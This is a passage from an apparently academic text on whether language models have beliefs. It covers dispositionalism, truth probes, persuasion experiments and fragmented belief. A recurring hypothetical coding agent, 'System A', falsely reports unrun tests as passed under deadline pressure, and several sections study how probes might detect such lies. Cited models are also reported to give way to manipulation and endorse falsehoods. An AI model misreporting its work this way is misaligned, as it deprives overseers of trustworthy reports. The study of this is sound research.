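In a more recent paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives his position a new name, superficialism. It holds that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, which for him are facts about what she does, experiences and concludes, or would in other circumstances. The structure of her brain matters only because it supports those tendencies. On this view, an alien with completely different insides would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them.

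His argument for this is partly practical. Suppose we kept the word "belief" for people who work inside as we do, and used "schmelief" for people who have the same tendencies but work differently inside. We would soon want a third word for what the two groups share. That word would be the useful one, because we usually want to know how people will act, feel and reason, and rarely know how they work inside. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, among others, regard this neglect of inner workings as unscientific.

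Schwitzgebel's view is hard to apply to AI because it counts experiences such as surprise and doubt among the tendencies that make up a belief. He holds that an entity with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer. If System A has none, it would be in between about its rule even if it followed the rule in all 500 trials, and also about whether Paris is the capital of France. The label would then apply to all of System A's apparent beliefs, so it couldn't separate the firm ones from the erratic ones. Schwitzgebel also doesn't expect researchers to agree soon on which systems, if any, are conscious.

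Schwitzgebel therefore introduces *belief\** (with an asterisk), which requires the right behavioural tendencies and those cognitive tendencies that we can describe in terms of behaviour. Saying that a system believes\* something doesn't imply that it is or isn't conscious. A system can then be in between for an informative reason, namely that it behaves like a believer in some settings and not in others. He expects people to find the asterisk a nuisance and eventually drop it.

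### Five conditions for a language model

Schwitzgebel lists five conditions under which a language model might have a belief\* that *P*, where *P* is any claim. The table paraphrases these conditions and applies them to System A, using the system's rule about reporting tests as *P*.

| Condition | System A |
|---|---|
| It consistently affirms *P* when someone asks directly | Met, in 100 of 100 trials |
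| It often affirms *P*, or writes things that fit with *P*, when *P* is relevant to another topic | Met when it advises someone else, in 96 of 100 |
| It rarely denies *P*, professes ignorance of *P*, or denies what plainly follows from *P* | Not measured, since a false report breaks the rule without denying it |
| It commonly draws conclusions from *P* that matter to what it is about to write | Doubtful, with 95, 80 and 45 accurate reports in its own work |
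| These tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against *P* | Not measured, since no one has argued with it |

Under the condition about drawing conclusions, if System A accepts its rule and no test has run, it should conclude that it mustn't report a pass. Under the deadline it reports one anyway in 55 trials. It might have failed to draw the conclusion, or drawn it and acted against it. To find out, an evaluator could copy a run just before the report, ask one copy whether it may report this test as passed, and let the other continue undisturbed. If the first copy regularly answers yes, that is evidence against System A having the belief\*. If it answers no while the other files a false report, System A probably has the belief\*, and the fault lies in how much it values keeping the rule or how well it controls its actions.

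Schwitzgebel wrote these conditions for a model that only produces text. For robots, he also counts movements. Suppose someone secretly moves a patient's pills, and a nursing robot rolls to the old drawer and asks whether anybody has moved them. It is natural to say the robot believed\* they were still there. A coding agent acts through its tools, so presumably its actions should count too. System A would then be an in-between case of believing\* its rule, because it affirms the rule perfectly but follows it unevenly.

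Real models can meet the conditions for one claim and fail them for another. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it answered correctly or was simply wrong. He doubts that it had any belief\* on the matter. But he found that models were consistent about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and drew sensible conclusions from them. A newer model might well answer the chemistry question correctly.

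There is no sharp line between these cases, and Schwitzgebel doesn't draw one. He says that attributing a belief\* need only be "good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purposes at hand". A developer who always tells System A that a reviewer will check its work could reasonably say that the system believes\* its rule, but someone planning to leave it alone overnight with unreliable tools should not rely on that description.

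### How stable are a model's firmest claims?

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) define core beliefs as commitments on which so much else depends that giving them up would force wide revisions. People are supposed to protect such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. To find out whether language models do the same, the researchers tested how stable the models' claims were under heavy pressure.

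They chose five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 into each of them, and then did the same with eight successors in February 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. After a model had rejected a statement, the user challenged it in four ways:

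- by arguing that the model only repeats its training data and can't check it
- by appealing to friendship and trust
- by turning the model's earlier concessions against it
- by criticising the way it argued, for example as a habit of conceding a point and then escaping the consequences.

None of these challenges offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement on the true one, but not if it merely admitted that it wasn't certain.

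All eight October models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to move them all. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much harder to shift. They pointed out the manipulation and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they too gave way after more abstract arguments. Typically a model conceded that it couldn't validate its own reasoning without circularity, then accepted that it therefore had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. Some held out until the user began criticising how they argued.

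This bears directly on the condition that a belief\* should be stable unless the system meets new evidence, because the models changed their answers without any. The Barcelona case closely resembles Schwitzgebel's example about Paris, and he refers readers to related work by the same three researchers.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model failed there in any of the five. A model that gave way at that turn in one conversation out of ten would have a 41% chance of being marked as failing (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, if the runs were independent), and would then get the same mark as a model that always gave way. The marks also don't distinguish endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement, which is a much smaller retreat. The number of turns is also hard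 to interpret because the paper gives two accounts of the procedure. In one, every conversation followed the same 20 steps to the end. In the other, the challenges depended on the model's replies and stopped once it gave way.

Some of the models may have been playing along. After a long appeal to trust, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then described such a world in a passage beginning "If the Earth is flat". This could be a change of mind or, just as easily, storytelling. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers but acknowledge that they couldn't detect unstated pretence. They also didn't test people, who might show similar conflicts. A philosophy student, for example, might suspend judgement about the external world during a seminar and still look both ways when she crosses the road afterwards.

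Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models didn't protect these claims as core beliefs under these conditions. The models could still have a belief\* that the Earth is round, since Schwitzgebel asks for relative stability and the models firmly rejected the falsehood at the start of each new conversation. The results are best treated as another part of the models' profiles. An evaluator could extend System A's table in the same way, by having a user argue for 20 turns that the system's rule is pointless and counting how often the system still affirms the rule at the end.

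### Grading belief on several scales

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) proposes that we stop treating belief as something a system either has or lacks. The paper sets aside consciousness and whether a model's internal states have genuine content. It distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, such as nausea, which are tied to particular bodily mechanisms, from "shallow" ones, which we apply mainly on the basis of stable behaviour. Belief is relatively shallow, so a system built very differently from a human might still have beliefs.

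The proposal draws on the philosopher Andy Egan's work on delusions. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into the rest of their picture of the world by, for instance, explaining who made the switch and why. Egan suggests that their state lies between believing and imagining. A state can resemble belief to different degrees in several respects, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information in reasoning, and how much feeling it carries. Ordinary beliefs vary in these ways too. People feel strongly about their political convictions and tie them to their identity, but they readily change their minds about where they left their glasses.

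On these scales, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* places language models well above a chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only the game. A language model has belief-like states about almost any subject and can combine them to reach new conclusions. These states differ from human beliefs in other ways. For example, what a model picks up from a user often lasts only as long as the conversation.

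Schwitzgebel considers how much of a belief's usual profile is present, whereas these scales describe what sort of belief-like state it is. The paper offers no way to measure a position on any of the scales or to weigh one scale against another, so we can't yet use them to tell whether one model believes something more fully than another does. The scales would also have to allow for context. System A uses its rule well when it advises others and badly when it works under a deadline, and a single score for "use in reasoning" would average the two.

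## Does belief require a stored representation, and do language models have one?

Dispositionalists set aside the mechanism behind a system's tendencies, but representationalists think it is essential to belief. On the representationalist view, Kai believes the fact about garden snails because Kai has stored it in memory and can use it.

### Belief as something stored

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, describe a belief as a relation between a thinker and a mental representation. The relation distinguishes belief from other attitudes. If one person believes that the beer is cold, another hopes so and a third doubts it, all three have a representation with the same content, but it plays a different role in each mind. They dislike the picture, often used by philosophers, of a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold copies of the same sentence, because it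 suggests a single undivided store, whereas representationalism is compatible with almost any arrangement of memory.

A theory like this also has to explain what makes an internal state represent anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske started from information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. In the strict version that Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state *S* carries the information that *p* if and only if

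Pr(*p* | *S*) = 1,

given certain background conditions. Other philosophers ask only that *S* make *p* more likely. Dretske needed a further step, because a state that guarantees *p* can never be wrong and beliefs often are. He held that what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. A child who has learned to recognise cats can then mistake a fox for one at dusk, because the state that the fox triggers still means "cat".

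Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, added that a genuine representation has to help cause behaviour, in ways that fit ordinary reasoning about beliefs and desires. Sydney's representation of beer in the fridge should cause her to go there when she wants a beer, and to conclude that there is beer in the kitchen. Smoke carries information about fire but does not meet these conditions.

### What stored beliefs are supposed to explain

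Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists have discovered regularities in belief that a list of dispositions can describe but can't explain. In their simplest example, people who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of cards are faster and more accurate than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the cards are the same. A representationalist can explain that the second group does worse because its representation of the task contains two negations. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why they have that disposition.

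They also rely on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs clash. In a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, people spent time turning knobs for no purpose and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Some were paid $20 for the lie and others $1, and those who got $1 later rated the task more highly. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while people who got only $1 would have had to think badly of themselves, and avoided this by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable.

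Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the same idea to Schwitzgebel's story of Geraldine, who both denies and suspects that her son smokes marijuana, and who deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's child smokes it. They suggest that the topic activates two contradictory beliefs about her son, and that she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly.

In the sleeper effect, someone rejects a claim because she distrusts its source, but finds it more convincing as time passes. This makes sense if her memory stores the claim and gradually loses its link to the source. It is less clear why a disposition she never exercises would grow stronger. In an experiment on inference, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a "3" too briefly to notice it. They then responded faster to "8", but an equally brief "8" did not speed up their response to "3". Unconscious reasoning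 seems to follow the sentence's if-then form, not just an association between the two numbers.

If these findings hold up, they are good reasons to think that human minds contain structured representations. It's less obvious that these representations are what we mean by "belief", since a dispositionalist can treat them as only the cause of the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should identify belief with whatever best explains the regularities, so a dispositionalist who accepts that representations best explain them has given up dispositionalism. That reply will persuade people who want a term for scientific psychology more than people who want to describe Juliet to her students. Experiments on people also don't show whether a language model has similar representations, since it might draw the same inference in a different way.

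### How literal is "stored"?

Schwitzgebel replies by questioning the word "stored". In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he points out that nobody has a slip of paper in her brain that reads "there's a beer in the fridge". Perhaps a complicated process spread across the brain could count as storing that content, but representationalists then have to say when such a process counts.

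Schwitzgebel thinks representationalists face a dilemma. On a liberal reading of "stored", a system stores the content "there is beer in the fridge" whenever it has all the dispositions of someone who believes it. Representationalism then makes no prediction that dispositionalism doesn't, and the two differ only in vocabulary. On a strict reading, storage requires a particular internal design. The more exactly representationalists specify that design, the more likely they are to be wrong about it, and the less it matters to people who just want to know how someone will act and react. Schwitzgebel suspects that the real design is far messier than storing and retrieving sentences, and compares it to the almost uninterpretable insides of deep-learning systems.

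Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. She is unlikely to store all of these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually answer that she stores one and can quickly work out the others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think an experimenter could check this, because retrieving a stored belief should usually take less time than inferring a new one. They admit that reaction times alone aren't conclusive, since retrieving an old password can take longer than making an easy inference.

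The strict reading is therefore risky, as is any scientific hypothesis worth testing. Schwitzgebel allows, in a comment below the essay, that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture turned out to be perfectly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to think of belief as Mandelbaum does. So part of the dispute depends on what researchers find inside the system. Psychologists have to infer a person's inner workings from evidence such as reaction times, but researchers with access to a language model can record every number it computes.

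### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes using that access. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work badly on language models. An experimenter can't really pay a model for winning a bet, and it's unclear that the model would care about the money. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to show what the models believed, because models didn't make long-term plans or act in the world. This second reason is weaker for a coding agent like System A, which carries out long tasks and leaves records of them.

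They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. They set four criteria for counting such a representation as belief-like. The tests below draw on their examples.

| Criterion | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Decode it for settled facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and compare the results with the truth |
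| Coherence | It stays consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Check that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and that a claim and its negation get opposite values |
| Uniformity | It takes the same form across subjects | Find it with sentences about cities, then decode sentences about numbers in the same way |
| Use | The model relies on it as a believer relies on a belief | Change it inside the model and see whether the output changes to match |

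For degrees of belief, coherence also requires that the numbers satisfy the rules of probability, so that Pr(*A*) + Pr(not *A*) = 1. A representation can meet each criterion more or less fully, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

An imagined prompt illustrates the test for whether a model uses a representation. In the prompt, it is raining and the model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice.

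The criteria reflect what researchers can measure as well as what beliefs are like. To test accuracy, researchers need claims whose truth is settled, which rules out "humans have free will" and most claims about the future. Uniformity matters largely because it lets researchers decode a model's beliefs on subjects they haven't studied. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. Failing the uniformity criterion would show only that the model lacks a single representation of truth that researchers can find and use.

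### How researchers train a truth probe

The main tool for finding such a representation is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while processing a text. A simple probe can be trained on sentences labelled true or false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false).

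1. Researchers collect many statements and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record its activations at one layer, often for the last token. This gives a list of numbers, **h**, for each statement.
3. They give the probe these lists and the labels, but not the statements themselves.
4. The probe computes a score, *z* = **w** · **h** + *b*, by multiplying each activation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. It turns the score into a probability of truth, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). An algorithm adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.
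5. Researchers test the probe on statements that it didn't encounter in training.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the trained probe had **w** = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A statement with activations (2, 1) would score 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to a 0.82 probability of being true. A statement with activations (0.5, 1.5) would score −1.25, or a probability of 0.22. **w** defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe assigns a higher probability to statements further along it. Researchers therefore call it a "truth direction".

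According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues used a probe to predict the truth of clear-cut statements with 94% accuracy from the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a small model, after some extra processing of those activations. The most informative layers were in the middle of the network, so the model had separated true statements from false ones well before it produced any output.

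A poor result can come from the wrong kind of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes attempts to use DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's activations during reasoning to predict their final answers to multiple-choice questions. Simple probes on single tokens did little better than chance. Probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded, probably because no single token reliably carries the answer throughout long reasoning. The target in each case was the model's final answer, which need not be the correct one.

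Probes read a model's activations, which exist only while it is processing a text. What the model has learned lasts in its weights, so even a successful probe doesn't directly detect anything stored. A probe that works on "Paris is the capital of France" shows that the model distinguishes truth from falsehood when it processes the sentence. It doesn't show whether the weights hold that fact as a separate item or the model works it out from other things it has learned, much as someone might work out that there are fewer than 127 planets.

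### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe's accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain why with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. Researchers could then use probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

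That accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Othello-GPT might keep track of the board. Or its activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to reconstruct the board from them. In that case the model would neither represent the board nor use it.

Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board by editing its activations to correspond to a different board. Its moves changed to suit the new board, which is strong evidence that it used the representation. Researchers can do the same with grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing its representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, the model was using that representation to choose the next word.

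A language model's answers sometimes leave out information that the model encodes. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes language models that can encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in yes-or-no answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. Probes on its activations gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model's own forecasts. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it rates at 0.7 happen, for example. The researchers found the same result in GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

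A probe trained on the outcomes of past events may learn to correct the model's overconfidence. The well-calibrated probability would then belong to the model and probe together, and would not by itself show that the model contains information that its answers leave out. Only the test for use can show whether the model relies on that probability when it makes its own forecasts.

### Early probes and the problem of negation

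Early work shows how easily an accurate probe can mislead. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements and reported high accuracy. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, those statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly", so the reported accuracy did not show whether the probes worked on negated statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the probes on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It fell even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, so the probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth.

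In 2022, Burns and colleagues used coherence instead of labels, looking for a way to assign probabilities that gave a statement and its negation opposite values. This method doesn't require knowing which statements are true, but many properties other than truth meet the same condition. Being believed by most people in the West nearly meets it, and a probe that labelled every truth false and every falsehood true would meet it perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they changed how the sentences used negation.

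Further experiments by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 had mixed results. They could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by changing activations along a supposed truth direction. This is evidence that the model uses that direction. Friedman and Duede report that larger models had a clear linear representation of truth that worked across different sets of statements. But Marks and Tegmark also found cases in which the direction for ordinary statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. One of their explanations was that a model might represent the truth of several kinds of statement without having a single representation of truth.

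Bürger and colleagues offered a more precise account, which also helps explain why the early probes failed. As Friedman and Duede describe it, models have two relevant directions. One, *t*<sub>G</sub>, tracks truth in general, while the other, *t*<sub>P</sub>, depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, a statement moves the activations away from their average by

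*s* *t*<sub>G</sub> + *s* *q* *t*<sub>P</sub>,

where *s* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *q* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True affirmative statements therefore lie along *t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>, and a probe that has met only affirmative statements will learn roughly that direction. True negated statements lie along *t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>. The probe's score for one of them is

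(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) · (*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) = |*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|².

If the two directions are about equally strong, the score is close to zero and the probe does no better than chance. A probe that isolates *t*<sub>G</sub> avoids the problem. The early probes that failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests may have learned the wrong mixture of the two directions, so their failures don't show that models lack a general representation of truth.

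### More recent evidence

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained probes on the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, and on individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Large models did well on accuracy, with activations that strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use. When the researchers added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations, the models' later behaviour reliably changed. This intervention turns **h** into **h** + *α***w**, where *α* sets its strength. Results for coherence were only moderate. For uniformity, probes trained on varied material found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for individual attention heads were especially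 encouraging.

This is much better evidence than an accuracy score alone, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have belief-like attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts. The uniformity result is limited, though. A probe trained on cities, animals and history has to find a direction that works for all three, but that direction may not work for other material, such as computer code. This matters if a developer wants to apply the probe to a coding agent. The moderate coherence result also matters, because a representation that changes when someone rewords a sentence may track the wording more than the fact.

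Goldstein and Levinstein use a wider test, asking whether language models have internal representations and then whether the models have stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. A model's activations carry information and affect its output, and they can also mirror the structure of what they represent. For example, a probe can arrange Llama-2's activations for place names so that they closely match a map. Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions by combining separately stored facts, and found that it uses many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. These findings help to answer Schwitzgebel's dilemma about storage, because they concern specific internal features of a model, beyond its dispositions, and experiments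 could have refuted them.

They find the evidence on action inconclusive. On the theories they consider, a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as pursuing goals based on a view of the world. The way models play strategic games suggests that they meet this condition, but doesn't establish it. A system could represent a great deal about the world and still act too haphazardly to count as believing or wanting anything.

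A representation can affect what a model writes next without guiding its conduct in the way a belief would. If someone pushes the representation of "the bridge is closed" towards false, a model may answer "no" when asked whether the bridge is closed. A route-planning agent that believed the bridge was open should also start sending lorries across it. This difference helps explain an apparent disagreement over whether models use their truth representations. Mendozza and Søgaard found that changing a truth representation reliably changes behaviour, but Friedman and Duede cite Goldstein and Levinstein for the view that the evidence is unclear.

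### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs even if all four criteria are met. Their main objection relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. An accountant who thinks a client will probably pay may still draw up next month's budget as if he won't. She accepts that the client won't pay, but she doesn't believe it.

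A representation of something the accountant merely accepts could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require. It affects what she does, has to fit with her other assumptions and can be about any subject. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance by how they vary. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the accountant were deciding whether to sue the client, she might drop the assumption without learning anything new about him. A probe that only sorts true statements from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

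They also worry that researchers will find whatever concept they train a probe to look for. In Othello-GPT, for instance, describing squares as "mine" and "yours" gives very different results from describing them as "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe for truth might really be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in most collections of settled facts. Researchers could adjust the training data to separate truth from a few such alternatives, but not from ones nobody has thought of.

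The objection about acceptance applies to the usual experiments, which test a model on lists of unconnected sentences, but it doesn't show that probes could never help. An evaluator could tell a coding agent to assume that a software library is safe to use, then separately vary the evidence about the library and how serious a mistake would be, probing the agent's activations each time. If the reading changes with the evidence but not with the seriousness of a mistake, it behaves more like a belief, whereas if it changes with the seriousness when the evidence is the same, it behaves more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede point out that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself. The experiment would also depend on varying the agent's circumstances, so the probe would add to a careful study of behaviour but couldn't replace it.

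### What a probe could show about System A

A probe could help most in deciding whether System A's 55 false reports under the deadline were honest mistakes or something closer to lies. An evaluator could train a probe on other trials, using the command log to label whether the test ran, and apply it to System A's activations just before each report. If the probe's output was "did not run" for nearly all of the 55, that would be evidence against honest mistakes. Even if System A's activations encoded every time that the test had not run, a probe with 94% accuracy would get about three of the 55 wrong on average.

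Training on labels from the log fits the probe to what actually happened, but the evaluator wants to detect what System A took to have happened. The two usually agree, so a probe could score well just by detecting an error message in the context window. The evaluator should therefore include trials in which a faulty tool prints a convincing "all tests passed" although no tests ran. If System A is fooled, a probe for its belief should give "ran", even though the log shows that no tests ran.

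The evaluator could test whether System A uses the representation by taking the 45 trials in which it reports accurately and pushing its activations from "did not run" towards "ran". If System A then starts reporting passes, the representation helps to determine its reports. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that System A doesn't rely on when reporting, and a reading of "did not run" in the other 55 trials would do little to explain why it reported a pass.

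The rule itself is much harder to study this way, because researchers check a probe's accuracy against settled facts, and the rule is a claim about what an agent ought to do. A probe trained on statements about geography might classify the rule as true, but that could just mean that most people would agree with it. A truth probe also doesn't measure how much System A *values* keeping the rule.

For a dispositionalist, a clear reading would help explain System A's profile but would not change the account of what it believes. A representationalist would give the reading more weight, but would also want to know whether the same representation guides System A in each setting. It might affect the advice System A gives others but not its own reports under a deadline. Or the probe might classify the rule as true when a reviewer is present and false when time is short. A representationalist could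 then suspect that System A has two conflicting beliefs about the rule, each guiding it in different circumstances.

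## Can one system hold conflicting beliefs?

Suppose System A believes its rule when it gives advice but, when under a deadline, believes it may report a pass for a test it never ran. It would then hold two beliefs that can't both be true. People seem to do this quite often, but the usual models of belief don't allow for it.

### The trouble with contradictions

Philosophers often model a person's beliefs as a single set of claims that is closed under inference, meaning it also contains everything that follows from its members. One contradiction in such a set brings in every other claim, so on this model someone who believes both that Nassau Street runs north–south and that it doesn't also believes everything else.

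1. Since Nassau Street runs north–south, it is true that either Nassau Street runs north–south or the Moon is made of cheese.
2. But Nassau Street doesn't run north–south.
3. So the Moon is made of cheese.

The same steps work for any claim in place of the one about the Moon. Degrees of belief don't help, because a claim and its negation can't both have a high probability.

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the railway and the street would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the third would be false.

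In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes how Lewis might have behaved. If someone asks him on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get from one to the other, he always sets off at right angles to the one he is on. Lewis acts on one sensible picture of the town in some places and on a different sensible picture in others. Egan argues that a single set of beliefs that allowed contradictions wouldn't explain this, because Lewis doesn't act like someone who thinks Princeton is geometrically impossible.

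Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented. He wrote of the whole body of them, "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Egan, borrowing an image from Seth Yalcin, compares this to steering by an atlas instead of a single map. On one of Lewis's maps the street and the railway both run north–south, and on the other they both run east–west. They are parallel on both maps, so his belief that they are parallel guides him whichever map he uses.

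A person can even act on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker, in which Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. To describe Ron fully, we have to specify which beliefs guide which kind of behaviour, and when. System A could do something similar in a single reply, by telling a developer never to report an unrun test as passed and then doing so itself.

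Egan also doubts that fragmentation is always irrational. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them apart from the rest limits the damage they can do.

### Access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent this idea with a simple access table. It lists the situations in which someone has to choose or answer, which they call elicitation conditions, and the information available to that person in each. Jack, for example, can't say who lives in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. The information is available to him when he starts from the name but not when he starts from the number.

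Another example shows why the conditions matter. One witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face, while a second witness does the reverse. "Believes that the culprit had a beard and believes that he didn't" is equally true of both witnesses, so a detective can't use it to predict what either will do next, but could use an access table.

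A table for System A might look like this.

| Elicitation condition | Information available about reporting tests | Trials in line with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about the rule | Report a pass only if the test ran | 100 |
| It advises someone else | The same | 96 |
| Its own work, with a reviewer mentioned | The same | 95 |
| Its own work, with no reviewer mentioned | The same, in most runs | 80 |
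| Its own work, under a deadline with a broken test tool | The same in some runs; nothing relevant, or something contrary, in others | 45 |

The last row is vague because a false report fits two descriptions. System A may be unable to access the rule, like Jack, or it may be using contrary information instead, like the witness. Only the second case would be a conflict of beliefs.

Elga and Rayo also connect the table to action. In the version that uses degrees of belief, which Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop into a theory of decisions, each condition *c* has its own set of probabilities. The rational action *a* is the one with the highest expected utility,

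EU<sub>*c*</sub>(*a*) = Σ Pr<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*),

summed over the possible states of the world *s*, where *U* measures how much the agent wants each outcome. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to System A, breaking the rule costs it 30 if the rule applies, and an honest "not run" is worth 0. If *p* is its probability that the rule applies, a false report is worth 10 − 30*p*. With *p* = 0.95 this is −18.5, so System A reports honestly. With *p* = 0.2 it is 4, and System A files the false report. So its conduct can change between conditions while its desires stay the same.

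A change in desires would explain the behaviour equally well. If *p* stays at 0.95 and the deadline raises the value of finishing to 40, a false report is worth 11.5. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, Egan (2021) asks whether an access table could also list different values for different conditions, and what would make such a fragmented set of values rational. This matters a great deal for a stated principle like System A's, since the system's values may be changing rather than its beliefs.

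Questioning a copy of the run just before the report won't easily settle this, because the question is itself an elicitation condition, probably one in which the rule is available. If the copy answers "no" and the original files a false report, the original may have known the rule but cared more about finishing, or the rule may not have been available to it when it wrote the report.

Unless two actions tie, the formula picks the same one every time in a given condition, yet System A's reports vary, and 45 of them are accurate. This is possibly because the runs diverge by chance early on. If System A restates the task in full in some runs and only mentions the deadline in others, the bottom row covers two conditions. An evaluator could check the transcripts for such a difference.

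### Separate stores

An access table does not describe what happens inside the believer. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers, some of whom care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or was printed on demand. Egan's general account is also functional, since it identifies fragments by the behaviour they guide.

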